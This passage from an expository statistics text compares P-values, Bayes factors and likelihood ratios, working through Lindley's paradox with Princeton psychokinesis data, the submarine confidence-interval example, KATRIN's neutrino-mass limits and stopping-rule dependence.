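The statistician Glenn Shafer had raised a related objection in "Lindley's Paradox" (Shafer, 1982), which Dobyns quotes at length. The less we know about a parameter, the more broadly we spread the prior, and the more strongly the Bayes factor counts against the values that the data point to. It seems wrong to treat our ignorance as evidence. Defenders of the Bayes factor see this as a virtue, because it penalises a hypothesis for being vague. Cousins reports that they call the penalty an "Ockham factor", after the principle that simpler explanations are preferable.

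The penalty is fair when the alternative is a claim that somebody makes, because a theory that allowed every success rate equally would deserve little credit when one particular rate turned up. But if the researcher chose the broad prior only because they had no better idea, the penalty is unfair, since the 12 to 1 ratio then depends on a prediction that nobody made. In the same year as Lindley's article, the statistician Maurice Bartlett pointed out that the result depends on the width of the alternative, which Lindley had left out of his formula.

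With a narrower alternative, the paradox appears only in larger samples. Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that, for any fixed prior, someone can construct data that produce it. If the alternative spread the rates evenly within 0.001 of one half, data with the same P-value of 0.0003 would favour neither hypothesis at about 185 billion pulses. At 1,000 pulses a second, the machine would have to run without a break for almost six years to produce that many.

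Dobyns suggests using the size of the experiment as a guide to the width, since it does not depend on the outcome. If the width shrank in proportion to the standard error, a given P-value would always correspond to about the same Bayes factor. But the alternative is a hypothesis about human minds, and its content would then depend on how long the laboratory ran the machine.

He also argues from error rates. Suppose the true rate is 0.5002 and an experiment has 150 million pulses. A test that rejects one half when the P-value is 0.01 or less would miss the effect 1% of the time. A Bayes factor with the even spread from 0 to 1 would wrongly favour one half 27% of the time. When the true rate is one half, however, the P-value test errs in 1% of experiments and the Bayes factor in only about 2 in 100,000. At this sample size, using the Bayes factor amounts to using a P-value test with a cutoff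 of about 0.00002. Which cutoff is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, and people who think psychokinesis very improbable will want a strict one.

### Is one half ever exactly right?

Another reply is that a parameter almost never has exactly the tested value, so the paradox concerns a hypothesis that nobody should believe. Wijayatunga (2025), in *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, attributes the conflict to using a single value to represent a small range of acceptable ones.

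The P-value and the Bayes factor would no longer disagree if small departures from one half did not matter. Suppose we count every rate from 0.499 to 0.501 as close enough to one half. The 95% interval lies inside that range, so the data provide no bits of information against it. If we spread the prior weight evenly over the range, the data also favour it by 500 to 1 over an even spread from 0 to 1.

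But this changes the question that the Princeton researchers asked. For them, even one extra success in 5,700 pulses would have been a major discovery if thought had caused it. Lindley had already accepted that in many problems, perhaps most, researchers want to know only whether the tested value is approximately right, for example whether a treatment has little or no effect. He thought telepathy was different, because a success rate of exactly one in five differs in kind from any other rate, however close. His more convincing example came from genetics, where genes on different chromosomes have a linkage parameter of exactly one half.

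Cousins makes a similar case for particle physics. Physicists often have good reason to believe that a theory is correct to a far greater precision than they can measure. The exact value then only has to approximate well a range much narrower than the standard error. Dobyns's own figures meet this condition. He calculates that if thought had no effect, the machine's success rate would have been within 0.0000011 of one half, about a fortieth of the standard error. Moving the tested value to either end of that range changes its likelihood by less than 10%. So although the objection to exact values is a good one for most medical treatments, it does not remove the paradox here.

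### A tiny bias in the machine

A constant fault in the machine could also cause a departure from one half without any psychokinesis. The laboratory's calibration tests showed only that any bias was smaller than 0.0002, which is larger than the observed excess of 0.000177. Dobyns answers that the volunteers aimed high about as often as they aimed low, so a machine that produced too many matches would help the high attempts and hurt the low ones. He derives his limit of 0.0000011, less than 1% of the excess, from the slight imbalance between the two, which was 52.5 million pulses against 52.0 million.

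This is a strong argument against constant bias, but it does not rule out a fault that varied with the volunteer's intention, such as errors in the records or selective reporting. Dobyns finds it hard to imagine that every visitor would have missed such a fault. He also considers whether the laboratory might have stopped collecting data when the results looked favourable. Even if it could have stopped after any trial, he puts the probability of so extreme a result at no more than 0.007, which is still about 7 bits.

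The published table of results gives another reason for caution, because one volunteer contributed about a fifth of the trials and more than half of the excess successes. The combined success rate of the other 32 was only 1.8 standard errors above one half (P = 0.07). That volunteer may have been gifted or lucky, or those sessions may have differed in some way. As in the antidepressant study, the bits do not distinguish between these explanations. The Bayes factor of 686 does not either, because the data would be exactly as probable if a fault had raised the success rate to 0.500177 as if psychokinesis had.

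Lindley's paper contains a more extreme example of the same problem. A Mrs Stewart had guessed 9,410 cards correctly out of 37,100, when chance would give 7,420. Lindley calculated that the probability of no telepathy was of the order of 10⁻¹⁴⁰, and called the evidence for her powers "rather strong". That figure rules out guessing with a one-in-five chance of success, but it would be just as small if she had cheated or seen some of the cards.

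### Two questions, and a better alternative

Aust and colleagues distinguish surprise from evidence, which explains why the data can give 11.7 bits against one half and still favour it by 12 to 1. But Lindley was complaining about people who treat a P-value of 0.05 as the same degree of doubt in every study, and the distinction helps them only if they stop doing so. It also doesn't settle which alternative to compare with one half, and depending on that choice, the ratio ranges from 12 to 1 against psychokinesis to 686 to 1 in favour. Even the most favourable ratio would raise a prior probability of one in a million to only about 1 in 1,460.

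A researcher who repeats the experiment can use the first result as the alternative, as Pawel did for the cartoon study. Jahn, Dunne and colleagues (2000), in *Mind/Machine Interaction Consortium*, describe an attempt by the Princeton laboratory and two German ones to reproduce the effect. With 227 volunteers and 300 million pulses, the success rate exceeded one half by 0.000017, about a sixth of the excess in the Princeton laboratory's earlier data, to which it had added since 1987. The P-value for one half was 0.55. The new data favour one half by about 12.5 to 1 over an alternative based on the earlier result and its uncertainty. This ratio is similar to the one that Dobyns rejected, but here the alternative is the effect that the laboratory had reported.

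Jahn and colleagues concluded that they had not confirmed their hypothesis, though they pointed to other irregularities in the data. They listed several possible reasons, including overlooked psychological conditions. The most radical was that the phenomenon might be impossible to repeat or predict, even statistically. That hypothesis, like intelligent design, has no likelihood until someone states how probable it makes each success rate.

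## A lost submarine and the neutrino's mass: intervals that depend on the choice of test

The Princeton data gave a P-value of 0.0003 whichever alternative a statistician preferred. But any P-value depends on which results we count as extreme, as it did for five heads in a row. When errors are normal, nearly everyone measures extremeness by distance from the estimate, so the P-value and the likelihood ratio can each be calculated from the other. In other problems, two valid tests can produce very different intervals from the same data.

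*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) shows this with an example adapted from older statistical writing. A 10-metre submersible has lost contact with its support ship. Its rescue hatch is exactly halfway along the hull, and the ship's crew have one chance to drop a line to it. Two bubbles rise to the surface. Each is equally likely to have come from any point along the hull, independently of the other. The parameter is the position of the hatch.

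### Two valid 50% intervals

One interval is the span between the two bubbles. Each bubble is equally likely to come from the bow side or the stern side of the hatch, so half the time they come from opposite sides and the hatch lies between them. The span is therefore a 50% confidence interval for the hatch's position.

A second interval uses the mean position of the two bubbles, which can be at most 5 metres from the hatch. The probability that it is within *c* metres of the hatch is

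1 − (1 − *c*/5)².

This equals one half when *c* is 5 − 5/√2, or about 1.46. The mean ± 1.46 metres is therefore also a 50% confidence interval.

No bubble can rise more than 5 metres from the hatch, so if the bubbles are *d* metres apart, the hatch must be within 5 − *d*/2 metres of their mean. The likelihood is the same at every position in that stretch and 0 everywhere outside it. The stretch is 10 − *d* metres long, so the bubbles locate the hatch well when they are far apart but hardly at all when they are close together.

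| Distance between bubbles | Length of the stretch where the hatch could be | Length of the span | How often the span contains the hatch at this distance | How often the mean ± 1.46 m does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 9.99 m | 1 cm | 0.1% | 29% |
| 50 cm | 9.5 m | 50 cm | 5% | 31% |
| 5 m | 5 m | 5 m | 100% | 59% |
| 9.99 m | 1 cm | 9.99 m | 100% | 100% |

The span between the bubbles is shortest when the crew know least about where the hatch is. When the bubbles are 1 centimetre apart, the span leaves out 99.9% of the possible positions, even though the data are just as likely under those positions as under the ones it includes. When the bubbles are 9.99 metres apart, the crew know where the hatch is to within a centimetre, yet 99.9% of the span consists of impossible positions. The other interval is always 2.93 metres long, so its length doesn't indicate how precisely the bubbles locate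 the hatch.

Both intervals still have 50% coverage when averaged over all possible distances between the bubbles. The bubbles are more than 5 metres apart a quarter of the time, and the span between them then always contains the hatch. In the remaining cases, it contains the hatch a third of the time.

### Nine bits against a position that fits as well as any

Each interval comes from a test, so one can also read it as a compatibility interval and count bits against the positions outside it. The span comes from a test that divides a position's distance from the mean by the distance between the bubbles. Its P-value works out as

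*p* = *d* / (*d* + 2 × distance from the mean).

Suppose the bubbles are 1 centimetre apart. Four valid tests of a hatch position 3 metres from the bubbles' mean give four different answers.

| What the test counts as extreme | P-value | Bits against the position |
|---|---|---|
| A large distance from the mean, relative to the distance between the bubbles | 0.0017 | 9.2 |
| A large distance from the mean | 0.16 | 2.6 |
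| A large distance from the mean, among pairs of bubbles 1 cm apart | 0.40 | 1.3 |
| A low likelihood, relative to the best-fitting position | 1 | 0 |

The likelihood ratio between this position and any other possible one is 1. Someone using the first test would still report more surprise against it than nine heads in a row would give against a fair coin. Even the 95% interval from that test would be only 19 centimetres long. The tests also give high P-values to positions that cannot be right. If the bubbles are 9.99 metres apart, the hatch cannot be 1 metre from their mean, but the first test gives that position a P-value of 0.83 and the second gives it 0.64.

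The first test goes wrong because it treats the closeness of the bubbles as a sign of precision. That would make sense if the size of the errors were unknown, since two measurements that agree suggest small errors. Student's t-test, the usual test for an average in that situation, uses the same ratio when there are two observations. But the crew know that the hull is 10 metres long, so they know how large the errors can be. Two bubbles 1 centimetre apart are unlikely wherever the hatch is, so their closeness alone is no evidence of its position.

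### Can a better procedure repair the interval?

Whenever the bubbles are more than 5 metres apart, the crew can cut the impossible positions from the span without losing any coverage. Morey and colleagues link this version to a more powerful test, and it includes every false position less often than the two original intervals do. It is therefore better than both by Neyman's standard, but it is still 1 centimetre long when the bubbles are 1 centimetre apart.

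Excluding false values as often as possible can even make matters worse. The shortened span is 2.5 metres long on average. A crew could reduce the average to 2.36 metres by reporting every possible hatch position when the bubbles are more than 2.93 metres apart and an empty interval otherwise. Bubbles are that far apart half the time, so this procedure also has 50% coverage. Its average is lower because it reports an empty interval whenever the hatch is hard to locate, which is no use to a crew whose bubbles are close together.

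Fisher's remedy was to judge an interval only against cases that resemble the actual one in relevant respects, which here means other pairs of bubbles the same distance *d* apart. Among such pairs, the mean is equally likely to be anywhere within 5 − *d*/2 metres of the hatch. The hatch must therefore lie within that distance of the observed mean, and the central half of this range contains it half the time, whatever the value of *d*. This interval is about 5 metres long for bubbles 1 centimetre apart and 5 millimetres long for bubbles 9.99 metres apart, so its length is no longer misleading. Yet it is worse than the shortened span by Neyman's standard, because it is longer on average, at 3.33 metres, and includes false positions more often.

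The same interval is a Bayesian credible interval if every position has equal prior weight. Perezgonzalez (2017), in a commentary on Morey and colleagues, suggests that the difference between confidence and credible intervals may not matter in practice when researchers use uninformative priors. He is right about this version of the submarine interval, but not about the others.

The data don't support the central half of the stretch over the outer half, which has the same likelihood and would also contain the hatch half the time. Someone who wanted the interval to describe fit alone could use the last test in the table, which gives every possible position a P-value of 1 and every impossible one a P-value of 0. Its interval is the whole possible stretch at any confidence level. That interval doesn't help the crew choose a spot, but it accurately shows which positions two bubbles can rule out.

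The example is consistent with the compatibility reading, but it shows that the reading is only as good as the test behind it. The description "the P-value exceeds 0.05" is incomplete unless it names the test.

### Does the example attack only bad procedures?

One objection is that the submarine example shows only that some procedures are poor and that no competent statistician would use them. Replication Index's *Statistics Wars and Submarines* (2018) calls propaganda a favourite weapon of statisticians and presents the submarine as a Bayesian attempt to discredit Neyman's intervals. Another post on the same blog, *The Fallacy of Placing Confidence in Bayesian Salvation* (2018), asks how likely it is that a group of psychologists would discover a fundamental flaw after 80 years.

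Morey and colleagues quote Fisher, who had already raised this problem in 1934, when he told Neyman that his theory involved "the loss of uniqueness in the result" and a danger of apparently contradictory inferences. The objection about poor procedures is partly right, since the crew do have a better interval. But that interval is inferior by the standards of coverage and power, so preferring it requires a reason from outside Neyman's theory, such as Fisher's advice about relevant cases or the shape of the likelihood.

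Ordinary procedures have a milder form of the same problem. *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, a reply by Morey and his colleagues to other critics, uses the nonsense word "bunky" to show that the trouble does not come from the meaning of "probability". An interval is 95% bunky if it comes from a procedure with 95% coverage. Suppose ten measurements average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.21, which gives a t interval from 0.10 to 0.40. We then learn from a reliable source that the true standard deviation is 0.15. The procedure still has 95% coverage, but among samples with a standard deviation of 0.21, about 99.8% of its intervals would contain the true average. The interval is therefore both 95% and 99.8% bunky, depending on which set of samples we consider.

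### Intervals that shrink to nothing

Morey and colleagues give an example from ordinary psychological statistics in which a very short interval does not mean that the study was very precise, although it usually suggests this. Suppose an experiment has three groups of ten people, and the researcher wants to know what share of the variation in scores comes from differences between the groups. The usual statistic, *F*, compares the variation between group averages with the variation within groups. If the groups do not really differ, *F* averages about 1.

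In this example, *F* is 0.18, so the group averages are closer together than chance would usually leave them. A method J. H. Steiger published in 2004 gives a 68% interval for the share from 0 to 0.01. With a slightly smaller *F*, the interval is empty. It reappears when the confidence level is raised to 70%, although nothing important about the data has changed at either step.

The length of an interval depends on how high the P-value curve peaks as well as how fast it falls. In the examples with normal errors, the curve always peaked at 1. Here, the groups are more alike than a share of 0 predicts, and no share can be less than 0. The interval is short because the highest P-value for any possible share is 0.33, barely above the cutoff of 0.32 for a 68% interval.

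The likelihoods show that the experiment has established little. The data favour a share of 0 over 0.05 by only 1.9 to 1 and over 0.10 by only 3.9 to 1, although 0.05 and 0.10 are both far outside the interval. It would therefore be a serious mistake to take the interval as strong support for "almost no difference".

Some statisticians read an empty interval as a warning that the model is wrong, since the test has rejected every value the model allows. That is sensible if the misfit is large. In this experiment, a share of 0 has only 1.6 bits against it, which is close to the average for pure noise, so a mildly unusual sample explains the result well enough. Morey and colleagues point out that the P-value is more useful here than the interval because it shows how bad the misfit is. The interval is empty whether the misfit barely passes the cutoff or is enormous.

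### A negative squared mass

Physicists face the same problem when they try to measure the mass of the neutrino, which is so light that nobody has yet succeeded. The KATRIN experiment in Karlsruhe, Germany, uses tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. When a tritium nucleus decays, it emits an electron and an antineutrino, which share the available energy. If the antineutrino has mass, less energy is left for the fastest electrons, which changes the number of electrons near the maximum energy. That change depends on the square of the mass, so KATRIN estimates the squared mass.

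In *Direct neutrino-mass measurement based on 259 days of KATRIN data*, Aker, Batzler and colleagues (2024) analysed 36 million electrons. Their best-fitting squared mass was −0.14 eV², with an error of about +0.13 or −0.15. The electronvolt (eV) is a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass. A squared mass can't be negative, but the team let the fit go below 0 so that chance errors could push the estimate in either direction. If the true value were 0, an estimate this low or lower would occur about 14% of the time.

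They then used two methods to calculate an upper limit on the mass at 90% confidence. One gave 0.45 eV and the other 0.31 eV.

The 0.31 comes from a method by the physicists Gary Feldman and Robert Cousins. For each candidate mass, they take every estimate the experiment might produce and compare its probability under that mass with its probability under the physically possible mass that fits it best. They rank the estimates by this ratio and accept them from the top until the accepted estimates have a total probability of 90% under the candidate mass. They reject the candidate if the actual estimate is not among those accepted. A more negative estimate gives a smaller upper limit.

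Aker and colleagues preferred a method by Alexey Lokhov and Fyodor Tkachov. In this method, only high estimates count as evidence of misfit for masses below the experiment's sensitivity of 0.45 eV. A negative estimate, however low, therefore cannot reject any of those masses. Every negative estimate gives the same upper limit, 0.45 eV.

A mass of 0.4 eV is inside one interval and outside the other. If we treat the error as normal with a standard error of 0.13 eV², an ordinary two-sided test gives this mass a P-value of 0.02, while a test that counts only high estimates as extreme gives it 0.99. The likelihood ratio favours a mass of 0 over 0.4 eV by about 8 to 1, whichever test the team uses.

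A Bayesian limit also depends on a choice, because it requires a prior. With the same normal error, a prior flat in the squared mass gives a 90% limit of about 0.38 eV, and one flat in the mass gives about 0.31 eV. After KATRIN's first campaign, *Analysis methods for the first KATRIN neutrino-mass measurement* (2021) reported a limit of 1.1 eV from the Lokhov–Tkachov method and 0.9 eV from a Bayesian one.

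### Why the team refused the tighter limit

The 0.31 eV limit is lower only because the estimate fell below 0, not because the data are more precise. Drexlin and Weinheimer (2026) explain in *KATRIN experiment* that a fault could also produce a negative estimate. If the analysis does not account for something that spreads out the electrons' energies, the estimated squared mass falls by twice the variance of that spread. With the Feldman–Cousins method, such an oversight would produce a tighter limit on the mass.

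By that formula, an overlooked spread of 0.26 eV would account for the whole −0.14 eV². KATRIN has measured a spread of typically around 0.03 eV from electrically charged gas in its source, so 0.26 eV would be a large fault to miss. The fit to the electron energies was also good, with a P-value of 0.84. Chance is an adequate explanation for this estimate, but the team had reason to be careful. After the first full analysis, they discovered that they had wrongly combined two parts of one campaign, and separating them moved that campaign's estimate by about −0.1 eV².

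Suppose the estimate had been −0.30 eV² with the same standard error. An ordinary 90% interval would run from −0.51 to −0.09 eV² and contain no possible squared mass. The Feldman–Cousins limit would fall to about 0.2 eV, and the data would favour a mass of 0 over 0.45 eV by about 120 to 1, compared with 18 to 1 for the actual estimate. But the bits against a mass of 0 would rise from 1.8 to 5.6, and every larger mass would fit even worse. The likelihood ratio would favour a mass of 0 more strongly, but the assumptions behind it would be harder to trust, as with the two refuted values in the earlier example of gross errors.

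The actual data favour 0 over 0.05 eV, the mass that a planned successor to KATRIN aims to reach, by only 1.02 to 1, so they don't single out 0 either. Other experiments have shown that neutrinos have some mass, so 0 is useful here mainly as a stand-in for masses too small for KATRIN to detect.

More data will help to distinguish a chance error from a fault. *Light, lighter, neutrinos* (Mertens, 2025) reports that KATRIN finished taking data in October 2025, after 1,000 days. Drexlin and Weinheimer expect the full data to lower the sensitivity to about 0.30 eV, which corresponds to a standard error of roughly 0.055 eV². A chance error should then shrink towards 0. If the estimate stayed at −0.14 eV², it would be about 2.5 standard errors below 0, with 6.5 bits against a mass of 0, and a fault would be much more plausible.

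### The same tosses under two plans

A P-value can also depend on when the researcher planned to stop. Suppose someone tosses a coin twelve times and gets nine heads and three tails, with a tail on the last toss. If they planned twelve tosses, the results at least as extreme are nine or more heads, which a fair coin produces with probability 299/4096, or 0.073. If they planned to stop at the third tail, the results at least as extreme are nine or more heads before that tail. This requires at most two tails in the first eleven tosses, which a fair coin produces with probability 67/2048, or 0.033. The same tosses therefore give 3.8 bits against fairness under the first plan and 4.9 under the second, and a one-sided test at 0.05 rejects fairness only under the second. But under both plans, the result is 4.8 times as probable for a coin with a 75% chance of heads as for a fair one. The plan changes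 the number of orders in which the result could have occurred, and that number cancels when one probability is divided by the other.

Advocates of likelihood count this against P-values. The coin landed the same way in both cases, so they see no reason why tosses that never happened should affect the evidence. *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism* (2020) sets out the principle that experiments differing only in this kind of stopping rule provide equivalent evidence. It applies when the decision to stop gives no further information about the parameter. If the person stopped because a friend had secretly tested the coin, the stopping itself would be evidence. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) quotes the Bayesian statistician Jimmie Savage, who thought the principle "a scandal" when he first heard it in 1952 and later could hardly believe that anyone resisted it.

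Greenland's general answer to such complaints is the title of a 2019 article he cites in *Divergence vs. Decision P-values*, "Valid P-values behave exactly as they should". The stopping plan is one of the background assumptions, and it determines which results are possible. Ten heads and three tails is a possible result if the plan is to stop at the third tail, but not if the plan is to toss twelve times, so the same record ranks differently among the possible results under the two plans. This is a good defence against the charge of inconsistency, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that only the observed tosses matter.

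*To P or not to P* (2013) takes a third position, that researchers should leave P-values uncorrected for the stopping rule when they use them as evidence. Its simulations of a two-stage experiment confirm that uncorrected P-values are not equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 when the tested value is correct. The paper accepts this because its P-values are not meant to control error rates. But an interval built from them would no longer have guaranteed coverage, and 1.44 bits would no longer be the S-value's benchmark for pure noise. Someone who finds only the twelve results in a notebook can calculate the likelihood ratio, but needs to know why the tossing stopped to calculate a valid P-value.
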